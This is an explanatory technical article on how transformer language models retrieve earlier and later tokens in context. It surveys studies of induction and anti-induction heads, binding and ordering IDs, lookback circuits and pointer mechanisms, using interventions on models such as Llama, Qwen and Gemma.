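To find out whether more training would help, Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters separately on each task. Training strings had up to 100 characters and test strings had 101 to 200. During training, the researchers shifted all position numbers by a random amount so that the model would learn to use the higher ones. In the retrieval tests, the query character occurred only in the first half of the string, so the model had to retrieve over a long distance.

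Fine-tuning largely removed the gap between left and right. The fine-tuned models had perfect accuracy on the longer strings in all six tasks that have a C-RASP[pos] program, three in each direction. Accuracy dropped in both directions on the four tasks without such a program.

The results show that a pretrained transformer can learn leftward retrieval as a general procedure, but not how often training succeeds, because they include only runs in which the model had learned its training data completely. The gap was most fully documented in Llama and Qwen, while the fix was tested in a much smaller model from a different family.

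### Disabling each circuit

The researchers then checked whether pretrained and fine-tuned models used the two circuits when copying without repeats. They did this by cutting the flow of information in two passes.

In the first pass, they blocked each position in the input string from receiving anything from the position directly before it, in every head, and saved the resulting attention keys and values. These lacked the preceding character that a previous-token head would have put there. In the second pass, they swapped in some of the saved vectors when the model looked up a character. They replaced keys to disable induction and values to disable anti-induction. This matches the table above, where the preceding token is the address for the induction head and the payload for the anti-induction head.

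Disabling induction ruined forward copying but barely affected reversed copying, and disabling anti-induction did the opposite. In the fine-tuned models, accuracy on the affected task fell to zero. This is good evidence for two separate circuits, because general damage to the model would have hurt both tasks.

Fine-tuning on forward copying also strengthened the induction heads' attention to the relevant characters, and fine-tuning on reversed copying did the same for the anti-induction heads. In the pretrained models, the induction heads were stronger than the anti-induction heads, which fits the models' better performance at copying forwards.

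Induction and anti-induction circuits both start with a previous-token head, so fine-tuning can reuse one that pretraining has already built. In a model that Fittschen and colleagues pretrained on English text, removing both main previous-token heads lowered one induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01. A model that depends on such heads for induction already has the first half of an anti-induction circuit, but it still needs a head that matches a position's own token and copies the previous token carried there.

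### Architecture or training data

The evidence so far points to training data as the main cause of the gap. The theorem can't settle this alone, because it concerns which programs exist, not how easily a model learns them. But the small models trained from scratch needed no extra layers or heads for leftward retrieval, and the fine-tuned models kept none of the gap on long strings. Both results suggest that the architecture does not make leftward retrieval much harder to learn.

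Veitsman and colleagues suggest that pretraining produces more induction circuits because induction is the more natural task. Text repeats names, quotations and stock phrases in their original word order, and seldom in reverse. This is plausible, but they did not analyse the models' pretraining data to test it.

Whether text is harder to predict in one direction than the other is a separate question. In *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sahasrabudhe (2025) argues that the next-token training objective has no built-in bias toward a body of text or its reversal. In practice there is a small difference. In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) trained identical models on normal and reversed text. The loss, a measure of prediction error, was 2.88 in the normal direction and 2.902 in reverse for English, and 2.788 and 2.862 for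 French.

Those differences are too small to explain much here, and they also concern something else. A phrase that occurs twice in a text also occurs twice in the reversed text, so learning induction would still be very useful to a model trained on reversed text. In either direction, text rarely contains a sequence followed by its mirror image, which is the pattern an anti-induction head is useful for.

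In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested whether adding mirrored sequences to the training data would produce anti-induction heads in models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They mixed snippets into ordinary pretraining text. Each snippet consisted of 20 random tokens, a separator and the same tokens in reverse. At the start of training, half of the natural passages came with a snippet, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Other models received forward repeats, a mixture of both kinds, or no snippets.

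Anti-induction scores stayed close to zero in all of the models. This score is the share of attention that a token in the second copy of a sequence gives to the same token in the first copy, so it can range from 0 to 1. The highest score in the main experiments was about 0.04, in a model trained on forward repeats. Induction scores came close to 1 in the two smaller model sizes. In a separate test on the smallest model, raising the initial share of passages with snippets to 100 percent did not change the outcome.

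This is the best evidence against the idea that models fail at leftward retrieval only because their training data contains no examples of it, but the way Sabry and Belz measured the heads weakens it. Their test sequences were 500 random tokens followed by the same tokens in the same order. A head that becomes active only when a text starts to run in reverse would stay inactive on these sequences and score close to zero, even if it worked perfectly on reversed ones. They also did not test whether the models could complete a reversed sequence.

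The two studies also trained their models differently. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned on one task at a time, with 45,000 or more training strings, and corrected the model only on its answers. Sabry and Belz added snippets to a large amount of other text and phased them out by the end of training, so a circuit could have formed early and then faded. The results are compatible if concentrated training produces strong anti-induction heads and occasional exposure does not. Scoring Sabry and Belz's models on reversed sequences at several points during training would test this explanation.

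### Newer models

Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and far more capable models have appeared since. The gap between left and right narrowed with size and instruction tuning in the models Veitsman and colleagues tested, so it may be much smaller in newer models. Their test strings were also short. They note that it is still open whether the limits on generalising to longer inputs matter for a model already trained on very long texts.

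Tests on 2026 models have focused on forward copying, and repetition still causes errors. An induction head cannot determine which token to copy next if the current token has had several different continuations earlier in the text. When Veitsman and colleagues asked models to copy about 500 tokens of scrambled Latin filler text, nearly all the errors began at tokens with more than one earlier continuation. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports the same weakness in newer systems, whose accuracy fell as strings became longer and more repetitive. In *Copying Under Repetition* (2026), Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters when asked to copy 300 b's.

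Ordinary documents can be difficult to copy too. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied code exactly 97 percent of the time, literature 77 percent and contracts 56 percent. These experiments support the prediction that repetition makes copying unreliable. But they include no matching leftward task, so they can't show whether the newer models still retrieve what came after a token more reliably than what came before it.

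Repetition should cause the same problem for an anti-induction head. In "Ann loves pie, Pete loves pie", a search for "pie" finds two positions, one carrying "Ann" and the other "Pete". The head returns a mixture of both names unless something else in the question distinguishes them.

### Facts stored in the weights

Everything so far concerns text in the prompt, whereas the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2023, concerns facts that a model learned in training. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a model that has learned "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" and cannot complete "Mary Stone's husband is". If the original sentence is in the prompt, models can reverse it, because "Mary Stone" has a position there that can carry "Tom Smith". Otherwise there is no such position to attend to, and the model has to recall the name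 from its weights. Transformers can learn to do this. Wang and Sun trained ordinary left-to-right models in which every person and relation had its own single vector, and these models learned to reverse new facts. Reversal failed again when names were made of several tokens that different people shared. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that reversal worked only if training had made the model predict the first entity, here Tom Smith. Even then, the model appeared to store the two directions separately. When the sentence is in the prompt, one copy is enough, because an induction head can read it in one direction and an anti-induction head in the other.

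Repetition in the training data offers a way around the curse. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2025), in *RECALL*, trained a small transformer on sequences such as "79, 155, 264, 79", in which the first number returns at the end. Given 264, the model produced 79 and then 155, so it reached an earlier number by going forwards through the repeated one. They suggest that titles and refrains do the same in real texts. "Star-Spangled Banner", for example, occurs 73 times in the Wikipedia article on the American anthem. GPT-4 could give the line after "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there" but got the line before it wrong. They solved this by asking for the surrounding lines first and then for the preceding line, which worked for every text they tried with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, from a set of about 50 well-known poems, songs and speeches. They did not trace these answers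 to particular repeated phrases in the training data, so the prompt's success only indirectly supports their explanation. The second question is also easier simply because the model has already written out the line it needs and can attend to it in the context.

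## Numbering the groups

In "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model can connect "Ann" with "pie" without copying either word to the other's position, because both can carry the label "second". To answer "Who loves pie?", it matches "pie" in the question with the earlier "pie", copies its label, and looks for the name with the same label. The label moves from position 7 to 11 and then to 12, and the name moves from position 5 to 12, so every copy goes forwards.

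This method also handles the pair of texts on which a search for the word "pie" failed. The attention key at "Ann" contains "first" in both "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam" and "Ann loves jam, Pete loves pie". The attention query contains "first" for the first text and "second" for the other, so the score for "Ann" can change with the answer. The same labels also work for "What does Ann love?", where the model takes the label from "Ann" and uses it to find the food.

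Gur-Arieh and colleagues call retrieval by group number the positional mechanism. The number is the group's place in the list, not the token's place in the sequence, so adding words before the list doesn't change it.

### Binding IDs

In 2023, Feng and Steinhardt proposed that models attach an abstract label, which they called a binding ID, to both members of a pair. In their texts about people and countries, the vectors for a person and a country in group $k$ would be

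$$x_{\text{person}} = f(\text{person}) + b(k), \qquad x_{\text{country}} = g(\text{country}) + c(k)$$

where $f$ and $g$ represent the words and $b(k)$ and $c(k)$ represent the label. The two label vectors can differ, as long as a later attention head can match them.

If a model simply adds labels, an experimenter can exchange two of them by subtracting one and adding the other. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second labels by averaging over 500 texts, which cancelled out the individual words. They then exchanged the labels of the two countries without changing the countries. Before the exchange, LLaMA-30B answered at least 99 percent of questions correctly. Afterwards, it gave the original answer at most 3 percent of the time, because it connected each person with the other's country. Exchanging the labels of the two people had the same effect. Exchanging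 both pairs of labels restored accuracy to at least 97 percent. Adding random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

They also swapped the position encodings that the attention heads used for the two names. The answers barely changed, so the label is not the token's position number.

Most of these tests used rightward retrieval, but one variant tested leftward retrieval. The texts had sentences such as "Carol from Italy likes arts. Samuel from Italy likes swimming", and one kind of question gave the country and the hobby and asked for the name. Exchanging either the names' labels or the hobbies' labels cut accuracy from 100 percent to 3 percent or less, and exchanging both restored it to 99 percent. The model can therefore use the labels to find an earlier word from a later one just as well as the reverse, at least with two groups.

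One exception was a task whose prompt listed lettered options, such as "A: Negative" and "C: Positive", followed by a film review. The model had to return the letter matching the review's sentiment. This is leftward retrieval because each letter comes before its option. In Tulu-13B, the vectors at the end of the option's text held both the letter and the option, so the model had carried the letter forward instead of relying on a shared label.

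### Ordering IDs

A binding ID could be any tag that distinguishes one pair from another. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found that the tag mainly encodes order, and they called it an ordering ID. Their texts listed the contents of seven boxes, as in "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and then asked for the contents of one box. The object comes before its box, so this is also leftward retrieval.

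They collected the vectors at the box's letter in the question and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, one direction followed the order of the boxes. They then asked about the first box and moved its vector along that direction in equal steps. In one text, the boxes held coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. The model's answers after one to six steps were stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. The third answer should have been "coat". The order seems to lie on a continuous scale, so a step of fixed size can fall short of the next group or skip it.

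To separate order from token position, Dai and colleagues put filler of different lengths before the list. The value along the direction still followed the order of the boxes and was almost uncorrelated with the filler's length.

They also rewrote the texts so that the objects and boxes were unrelated, for example by mentioning an apple and then a box somewhere else. The ordering IDs of objects and boxes remained strongly correlated. An ordering ID therefore records an item's place among items of its kind, whether or not the text links it to anything. A model that relied on ordering IDs alone could connect the second object with the second box just because both came second.

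### The parts of a lookback

Prakash and colleagues worked out how a model could use these numbers from start to finish. They call the basic operation a lookback, and it has four parts:

- The source is the original piece of information, such as the number of a character in a story.
- The address is a copy of the source at a position that stores something useful.
- The pointer is another copy, at a later position that needs what is stored there.
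- The payload is the information next to the address.

The later position makes its attention query from the pointer, and the earlier position makes its attention key from the address. The pointer and address come from the same source, so the query and key match, and the head copies the payload forwards. In a lookback, the model has to copy the source to both places, whereas in an induction circuit the current token already matches the address because the word has appeared again.

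Their dataset, CausalToM, tests whether models can keep track of what characters believe. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither knows what the other did. The question is "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" The model predicts the answer at the colon after the word "Answer", and it gets there by two lookbacks:

| | Binding lookback | Answer lookback |
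|---|---|---|
| Source | "first character" at "Bob", "first object" at "bottle" | "first drink" at "beer" |
| Address, at "beer" | "first character" and "first object" | "first drink" |
| Pointer, at the final colon | "first character" and "first object" | "first drink" |
| Payload | "first drink" | the word "beer" |

While reading the story, the model copies Bob's number and the bottle's number to "beer", where it also stores the drink's own number. When it reads the question, it copies the same two numbers from the story to the names in the question, then to the final colon. At the colon, the binding lookback finds the matching pair at "beer" and retrieves the drink's number, "first drink". The answer lookback uses that number to return to "beer" and fetch the word.

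If the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, the pointer consists of "first character" and "second object". No drink has that pair as its address, and the correct answer is "unknown".

The answer to every CausalToM question is the drink, which is the last item in its group, so the drink's position can hold the numbers of both earlier items. For "Who filled the bottle?", the position of "Bob" could not hold the bottle's number, because "bottle" comes later. Two lookbacks could still work if the position of "bottle" stored Bob's number ("first character") as a payload. The final position would fetch that number and use it to find "Bob", whose position already holds it. Prakash and colleagues did not test this version.

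### Finding each part in Llama-3-70B-Instruct

To find the source, Prakash and colleagues used pairs of stories that listed the characters and containers in opposite orders. They swapped the vectors at the characters and containers, which changed the numbers there, and froze the vectors at the drinks. Doing this between layers 20 and 34 made the model answer with the other drink in the story. Without the freeze, the swap rarely changed the answer, as the theory predicts, because the address and the pointer both change and still match.

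To test the binding address and its payload, they reversed the order of the two sentences in a story, so that "beer" became the second drink and "coffee" the first. They then copied the vector for each drink from the reversed story to the same word in the original, which changed the drink's number but not the word. The model switched its answer to the other drink most reliably when they did this between layers 33 and 38.

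The clearest evidence for the answer lookback is the earlier example in which a transplant at the final position produced "beer", which was wrong for both stories. It shows that this position holds the pointer "first drink" between layers 34 and 52. After layer 56, the transplant carried over the word itself in all 80 cases, so the model replaces the pointer with the word between layers 52 and 56.

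These experiments used only stories for which the model had answered correctly, and Prakash and colleagues chose models that did well on the task. Llama-3-70B-Instruct correctly answered 95 percent of the questions about characters who could not observe each other, and the 8-billion-parameter version answered 35 percent. The two lookbacks explain how a capable model succeeds but may not describe what a weaker one does.

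### Storing addresses before the question

Prakash and colleagues argue that models learn lookbacks because they process a text without knowing what they will have to predict later. A story about Bob and Carla could be followed by a question about either character, container or drink. Working out every possible answer in advance would be wasteful. The model can instead store addresses next to information that may be useful, and construct a pointer once it reaches the question.

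The mask makes such preparation necessary because the model cannot add a missing address to "beer" once it reaches the question. This explains why lookbacks would be useful, but the experiments do not test whether training produces them for this reason.

The same constraint applies when a later sentence changes what a character knows. Some CausalToM stories end with a statement that Bob can observe Carla's actions. Bob then knows about the coffee, but the model can't revise the vector at "coffee" to record this. Prakash and colleagues found signs of a third lookback, which uses a label at the sentence about who can observe whom. Transplanting that sentence's vectors between layers 10 and 23 changed the answer, as did transplanting the vectors of the question and answer tokens after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, the answer changed only when both sets were transplanted together. This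 is what we would expect if the address were in one place and the pointer in the other. The researchers suspect that the payload is the observed character's number, but they can't confirm this using stories with only two characters.

### Changing a pair without rewriting it

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied texts in which the pairs change. For example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The model then reads an instruction to swap the items in R and S, followed by a question about what is in R. It could build a complete new list as soon as it reads the instruction, or it could keep the old pairs and change only the number it looks for, from "first" to "second", when it answers.

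The evidence favours the second method. When Oh and Demberg transplanted the vector at the end of the swap instruction, the effect was mostly limited to one box. Transplanting the vector at the final position had a stronger effect and worked for questions about all three boxes. The word "sock" also moved directly from its original position to the answer. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 100 percent for the full model and 34 percent for random sets of 38 heads.

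Next, they tested whether one group of these heads finds the object by matching labels. If it does, changing the label in either the attention query or the attention keys should redirect the heads to another group, and changing both should cancel out. The table gives the share of cases in which the most-attended group changed:

| What they changed | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention query | 47% | 6% |
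| Attention keys | 31% | 36% |
| Both | 12% | 27% |
| Random direction, for comparison | 6% | 12% |

Gemma 2 9B fits the prediction well. Llama 3.1 8B does not, because changing the query had no more effect than a random change, and changing both the query and the key did not make the two changes cancel out. In Gemma 3 12B, none of these shares was above 14 percent. Oh and Demberg conclude that Llama relies more on information in the keys. Their method assumes that each label lies along a straight direction, so it could have missed a label that the queries encode in a more complicated way. Most of the experiments used a single swap, so it is less clear how a model handles a long series of changes.

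### From a list to a grid

One number per person is not enough when a text states several facts about each person. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used texts in which, for example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. They found that the vector at each city encodes two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation. Berlin belongs to the second person and the second relation. The vectors form a rough grid when plotted along their two main directions, and each cell stands for one combination of person and relation.

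The signal was strongest in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, around layer 15. To test whether the model uses it, Dai and colleagues gave one example and asked for another of the same kind ("Sean is to Perm as Jose is to what?"). They then moved the vector at "Berlin" across the grid. The model's score for "Berlin" was highest when the vector was in its own cell and fell as it moved away. Pushing the vectors along these directions reduced accuracy sharply, while random directions had little effect. When they changed the relation number at "Perm" in the question, the answer shifted to the city with the new number. The model therefore seems to take the relation from the example and the person from "Jose", and to select the city in the cell where they meet.

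The second number followed the order in which the text first introduced the relations, even when the researchers shuffled or removed facts about later people, so it does not simply count each person's facts in order. Relations with similar meanings also had similar values, so this part of the label encodes some of their meaning as well as their order. The texts were synthetic, and the method worked on real documents only where they resembled the texts used to fit it. The study does not explain how a model computes the two numbers.

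### Where the numbers blur

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested the positional mechanism in their interventions on lists of 20 groups in Gemma 2 2B. If the group's number controls retrieval, transplanting a vector from a text about a different group should make the model return the item with that other group's number in the original list.

The number controlled the answer when it referred to a group at the start or end of the list, but it explained only about 20 percent of the model's behaviour for groups in the middle. Many of the remaining answers did not exactly match any of the proposed mechanisms. They came mostly from groups near the one the number referred to, and less often from groups farther away. This suggests that the number was still available in the middle of the list, but was often too imprecise to distinguish the tenth group from the ninth or eleventh.

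This was easy to miss in earlier experiments by Feng and Steinhardt and by Prakash and colleagues, which mostly used two or three groups, so every group was at an end or next to one. But some results hinted at it. In the seven-box experiment, the answer "map" came up twice where "coat" should have followed. Feng and Steinhardt also found that LLaMA-13B's accuracy fell to about 50 percent, no better than guessing, when they gave two pairs labels that were close together.

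A small calculation shows why the middle is harder. Suppose the attention key contained just one number for each group. The score would then rise or fall steadily along the list, so only the first or last group could come out on top. With two numbers, a middle group can win. Place the groups at equal distances $x_j$ from 0 to 1, and give group $j$ the attention key $(x_j, x_j^2)$. An attention query $\beta(2t, -1)$ then produces the score

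$$s_j = \beta(2t x_j - x_j^2) = \beta t^2 - \beta(x_j - t)^2$$

which is highest for the group at $t$ and falls with the square of the distance from it. Leave out the usual division by $\sqrt{d}$, and let every query have a length of 45. The middle group of three then gets 99.9 percent of the attention. In a list of 20, the tenth group gets only 17 percent, and its two neighbours get almost as much. The ends remain easy to find, because a query can point away from the whole rest of the list. With the same length, it gives the first group 91 percent and the last 99 percent.

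Real heads may arrange the numbers differently, but they do seem to have few dimensions for them. Lee and colleagues examined heads in Llama 3.1 8B that find the box containing a given object. The order label took up two or three dimensions of the attention queries and keys, while the object's identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either the order labels or the identity labels of two boxes moved some of the attention from one box to the other, and swapping both moved most of it. These heads can use the object's identity because the object comes before its box. In "Who loves pie?", the food comes after the name, so a head cannot use the food's identity to correct an imprecise number at "Ann".

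## Carrying forward a pointer that leads back to the answer

Models rarely confuse neighbouring groups in the middle of a long list, although they often would if they relied only on group numbers. In *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger report that accuracy stayed above 98 percent as their lists grew, even though the models relied less on the numbers. For "Who loves pie?", the name of the food cannot help at Ann's position, so something else has to distinguish her from her neighbours.

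Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose a reflexive mechanism in which the earlier "pie" stores a pointer back to "Ann", which the last position must then use to retrieve the name. An anti-induction head also relies on information stored at the food's position, but that information is the name itself, ready for output.

### The mechanism step by step

"Tim loves tea. Who loves tea?" has eight tokens, counting punctuation. The mechanism needs four attention steps:

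1. The first "tea", at position 3, attends to "Tim" and stores a label made from that name. This label is the pointer.
2. The second "tea", at position 7, attends to the first one because the words match, and copies the pointer.
3. The question mark, at position 8, attends to the second "tea" and copies the pointer again.
4. Position 8 makes its attention query from the pointer. The attention key at "Tim" matches, so position 8 attends to "Tim" and copies the name.

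| | "Tim" (1) | First "tea" (3) | Second "tea" (7) | "?" (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Tim | tea | tea | ? |
| After step 1 | Tim | tea, pointer to Tim | tea | ? |
| After step 2 | Tim | tea, pointer to Tim | tea, pointer to Tim | ? |
| After step 3 | Tim | tea, pointer to Tim | tea, pointer to Tim | ?, pointer to Tim |
| After step 4 | Tim | tea, pointer to Tim | tea, pointer to Tim | ?, pointer to Tim, the name "Tim" |

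The first column never changes, and all four copies go forwards. In the simplest version, each word $w$ has a label $c(w)$, and the attention key at position $j$ is the label of the token there, $c(t_j)$. The last position has received the pointer $c(\text{Tim})$, so its scores are

$$s_{8j} = \beta\, c(\text{Tim}) \cdot c(t_j)$$

If the labels are orthogonal unit vectors, the score is $\beta$ at "Tim" and zero everywhere else. The address at "Tim" is a label for "Tim", which the model can compute before it has any information about tea.

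The mask also determines when a model can use a pointer. If the query entity is at position $a$ and the target is at $b$, the pointer has to move from $b$ to $a$, which requires $b < a$. Lexical retrieval requires $a < b$, so only one of the two methods is available for any given query entity. A question that mentions several entities can allow both. If a model reads "John performed rock music on the piano" and is asked what music John performed on the piano, it can use lexical retrieval with "John", which comes before "rock", and a pointer with "piano", which comes after it.

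The experiments fit this division. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models used the reflexive mechanism when the target came first in its group, mainly the lexical mechanism when the target came last, and both when it came in the middle.

### One pair of texts, three predictions

To tell the mechanisms apart, the researchers used pairs of lists like these:

| Group | Original text | Counterfactual text |
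|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |

Suppose the original text ends with "Who loves tea?" and the counterfactual text with "Who loves pie?" The right answers are "Tim" and "Ann". An interchange intervention puts the last position's vector from the counterfactual run into the original run. The model's answer then depends on what this vector contained:

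| What controls the answer | How it applies to the original text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The group number, "second" | Return the second name | Joe |
| The query entity, "pie" | Return the name grouped with pie | Pete |
| A pointer to "Ann" | Return "Ann", wherever she is | Ann |
| Nothing in the transplanted vector | Answer the original question | Tim |

The example in *Mixing Mechanisms* uses the same lists, but the questions are about what Tim and Ann love. The predicted answer is "jam" for the number, "ale" for the query entity and "pie" for the pointer. If the transplant has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

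In the experiments, each mechanism could lead to any group in the list. In Gemma 2 2B, the last position held the decisive information in layers 16 to 18. In the middle of long lists, where the group number is imprecise, the pointer had a strong influence when the target came first in its group. The researchers found a similar pattern in nine models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

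### A pointer or the answer itself

A weakness of this design is that the pointer account predicts "Ann", which is also the correct answer to the counterfactual question. If the transplanted vector already contained the answer, the model would output "Ann" without following a pointer. An anti-induction head could produce such a vector by carrying her name forward to "pie".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues reduced this risk by looking for the last layer in each model at which the last position had not yet retrieved its answer, and transplanting there. In tests where the target came second in its group, these transplants produced the counterfactual answer no more often than chance. Transplants one or two layers later produced it in most cases. However, the model should rely little on pointers when the target comes second, so these tests don't show what the vector contains when the target comes first.

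For that, the researchers changed the counterfactual text so that its answer did not occur in the original. In their example, Ann loves cod in the counterfactual text, but nobody does in the original. A vector that already contained the answer should make the model output "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" should fail because the original text has no "cod" for it to lead to.

They ran this test on Gemma 2 2B with the target first in its group. At the last layer before retrieval, the model did not give the missing word, although with the unmodified texts it had given the word that the pointer predicted. One layer later, it did give the missing word.

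One layer later, the model output the word even though it was still absent from the text. This is evidence that a general tendency to avoid absent words was not hiding an answer already present at the earlier layer.

In a related test, when the word a pointer refers to is missing from the original text, the model uses the group number instead. Its answers then spread over the groups near the one with that number, as we would expect from an imprecise label.

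Another experiment left the word in the original text but blocked the last position from attending to it. After a transplant at the last layer before retrieval, the model could no longer give the word that the pointer led to. With the same block and a transplant one layer later, it still gave that word. This adds to the "cod" test by separating the word's presence in the text from the last position's ability to attend to it. If the earlier transplant had already carried the word forward for output, the model would not have needed to attend to it.

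Prakash and colleagues had seen Llama-3-70B-Instruct make a similar switch from carrying a reference to carrying the word it refers to, but their reference was a number. Here the reference still points to a particular word when that word moves to a different group.

The three-way comparison covers nine models, but the tests that separate the pointer from the answer come from the smallest, Gemma 2 2B. These tests are strong evidence that this model stores a pointer. It is less certain whether a 72-billion-parameter model also stores a pointer or stores the name itself.

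### Blocking the route

The account also predicts that the last position depends on the query entity in the question, which in turn depends on its own earlier occurrence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested both dependencies in Gemma 2 2B with attention knockouts, including those that revealed the search term in lexical retrieval. In the table, "question word" means the query entity in the question, such as the second "tea".

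| Blocked link | Place of the target in its group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | any | 98% |
| Last position to the token after the question word | any | 97% |
| Last position to the question word, layers 11–16 | any | 37% |
| Last position to the question word and the token after it | any | 8% |
| Last position and the token after the question word, both to the question word | any | 6% |
| Question word to its earlier occurrence and the token after that, layers 8–12 | first | 6% |
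| Question word to the correct answer in the text, all layers | second | 86% |
| Question word to all entities in the text, all layers | second | 90% |

In the upper rows, the last position depends on the question word wherever the target is in its group, so these results do not distinguish a pointer from the other signals.

The lower rows show that when the target comes first, accuracy falls to 6 percent if the question word can't get information from its earlier occurrence. Blocking the question word from the other entities in the same group has no effect. So in "Tim loves tea. Who loves tea?", the second "tea" gets its information from the first "tea", as step 2 requires. It does not seem to get it directly from "Tim", although the mask would allow that.

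When the target comes second, accuracy stays at 86 or 90 percent even with the links blocked in every layer, because the model can use the question word itself as the search term for lexical retrieval.

These figures do not separate the effect of losing the pointer from that of losing the group number. The information that "tea" is in the fourth group would also have to reach the second "tea" from the first, so the same block cuts off both. In leftward retrieval, the model then has nothing to search by. The drop to 6 percent is good evidence that the model uses this route, but the evidence that the route carries a pointer comes from the transplants.

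### Why the pointer is needed in earlier layers

Another transplant separates the pointer from the number at the earlier occurrence itself. The researchers reused the box experiment, in which the vectors at "A" and "Q" came from a text where the pen and the ball had swapped places, but reversed the question to ask what is in box Q.

The box letter is now the query entity, and the object is the target. After the replacement, the vector at "Q" comes from a text where Q contained the pen. Q is still the second box in both texts, so its number still leads to the ball. The model answered "pen", as it should if the vector at "Q" holds a pointer to Q's object.

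The same replacement worked in layers 12 to 19 for "Which box is the ball in?" and in layers 6 to 12 for "What is in box Q?". The vectors and the positions were the same for both questions, so the difference must come from how the model uses them.

In the first question, "Q" is the target. Its vector holds an address, which the last position reads at the end of the search. In the second question, "Q" is the query entity, and the vector at the earlier "Q" holds a pointer. The "Q" in the question has to copy this pointer before the last position can receive it. After that copy, it is too late to change the answer by replacing the vector at the earlier "Q".

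The knockout results match this timing. Information reaches the question word in layers 8 to 12 and moves from there to the last position in layers 11 to 16. The search for the target begins only after the last position has the complete signal, around layer 18. The reflexive mechanism needs an extra retrieval before the final one, so its signal must arrive earlier.

The mechanisms also differ in how many sequential attention steps they need. Lexical retrieval needs at least two. In one layer, the model can store the query entity at the target's position and pass the search term to the last position, and in a later layer it can fetch the target. The pointer's route through the question word needs four. Carrying the name itself forward would also need only two, because the last position could search for "tea" and take the name from there.

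The experiments don't show why the model would carry a pointer rather than the name itself. A pointer may work well with an imprecise group number, because both can contribute to the attention scores in the same search. The number could narrow the search to a few neighbouring names, and the pointer could select one of them. If the model carried the name instead, it would need some other way to combine it with the result of a search by number. A pointer might also help with names of several tokens, since it leads the model to a place from which it can copy the remaining tokens.

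### What the pointer contains

In the counterfactual text, "Ann" is the second name and comes after Joe and his ale. In the original text, "Ann" is the first name and nothing comes before it. The pointer transplanted from the counterfactual text still leads to "Ann" in the original, so it cannot depend on Ann's group number, the name's place in the token sequence or the words before it, which all differ between the two texts. Both occurrences share the word "Ann", so the pointer must identify that word in some form.

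The phrase "pointer to a token" is therefore slightly misleading, because the pointer leads to any suitable occurrence of the same word, even in a text that was not used to create it. If a name occurred twice in a list, a pointer based only on the word would match both occurrences equally well. This would not matter for "Who loves pie?", since either occurrence gives the right answer. The lists in these experiments never repeated an entity, so the results do not show whether the pointer also contains information that distinguishes two people called Ann.

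It also blurs the line between a pointer and an answer. A label that identifies "Ann" contains, in a sense, all the information needed to answer. Lee and colleagues describe the reflexive mechanism this way, as a sign that the model "has already solved the query in an earlier computation step". The "cod" test shows that the model cannot turn the label into a word without finding that word in the text, which is compatible with the label already identifying it.

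Models can hold the same information in more than one form. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) trained classifiers to read the traits of fictional characters from Qwen3-32B's vectors. The model stored a character's trait in one set of directions while processing that character's description, and in a largely separate set while processing the next character's. The weights of the two classifiers had a correlation of only 0.11. Pointers might likewise encode a name in directions that an attention head can match but the model's output layer cannot turn into a word.

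Bogdan and Lindsey found that the second form contained enough information to answer questions such as who the tall character was, but the model did not use it to answer them. Reading "Tim" from the vector at "tea" would therefore not be enough to show that the model uses it as a pointer. A token can also help a model find a name without storing that name, as He, Liu and colleagues (2026) found for the words around a name in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*. Transplants and knockouts are better evidence because they change what the model does.

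Some pointers do contain a location. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, studied Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which processes images as well as text. They gave it a row of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked, for example, which letter was inside the star. They then replaced the vector at the last token, a colon, with the one from a run with a different image and question.

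Up to layer 20, the transplant almost never changed the answer. In layers 23 to 29, the vector held the position of the other run's answer, and the model gave the letter at that position in its own image. If the other run's answer was in the fourth panel, for example, the model gave the letter in its own fourth panel. From layer 30, the vector held the answer itself, and the model gave the other run's letter in at least 95 percent of cases.

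The route resembles the one through the second "tea". A few attention heads at the shape's name in the question matched the name with the image and stored a pointer at the name's position. Other heads, which Gandikota and colleagues call relay heads, carried the pointer to the colon. Using just 16 relay heads to transfer a pointer from another run redirected the answer in 89 percent of cases. When the researchers blocked these heads from attending to the text, the model kept its correct answer in only 7.8 percent of cases, compared with 99.8 percent when they blocked random heads from the same layers.

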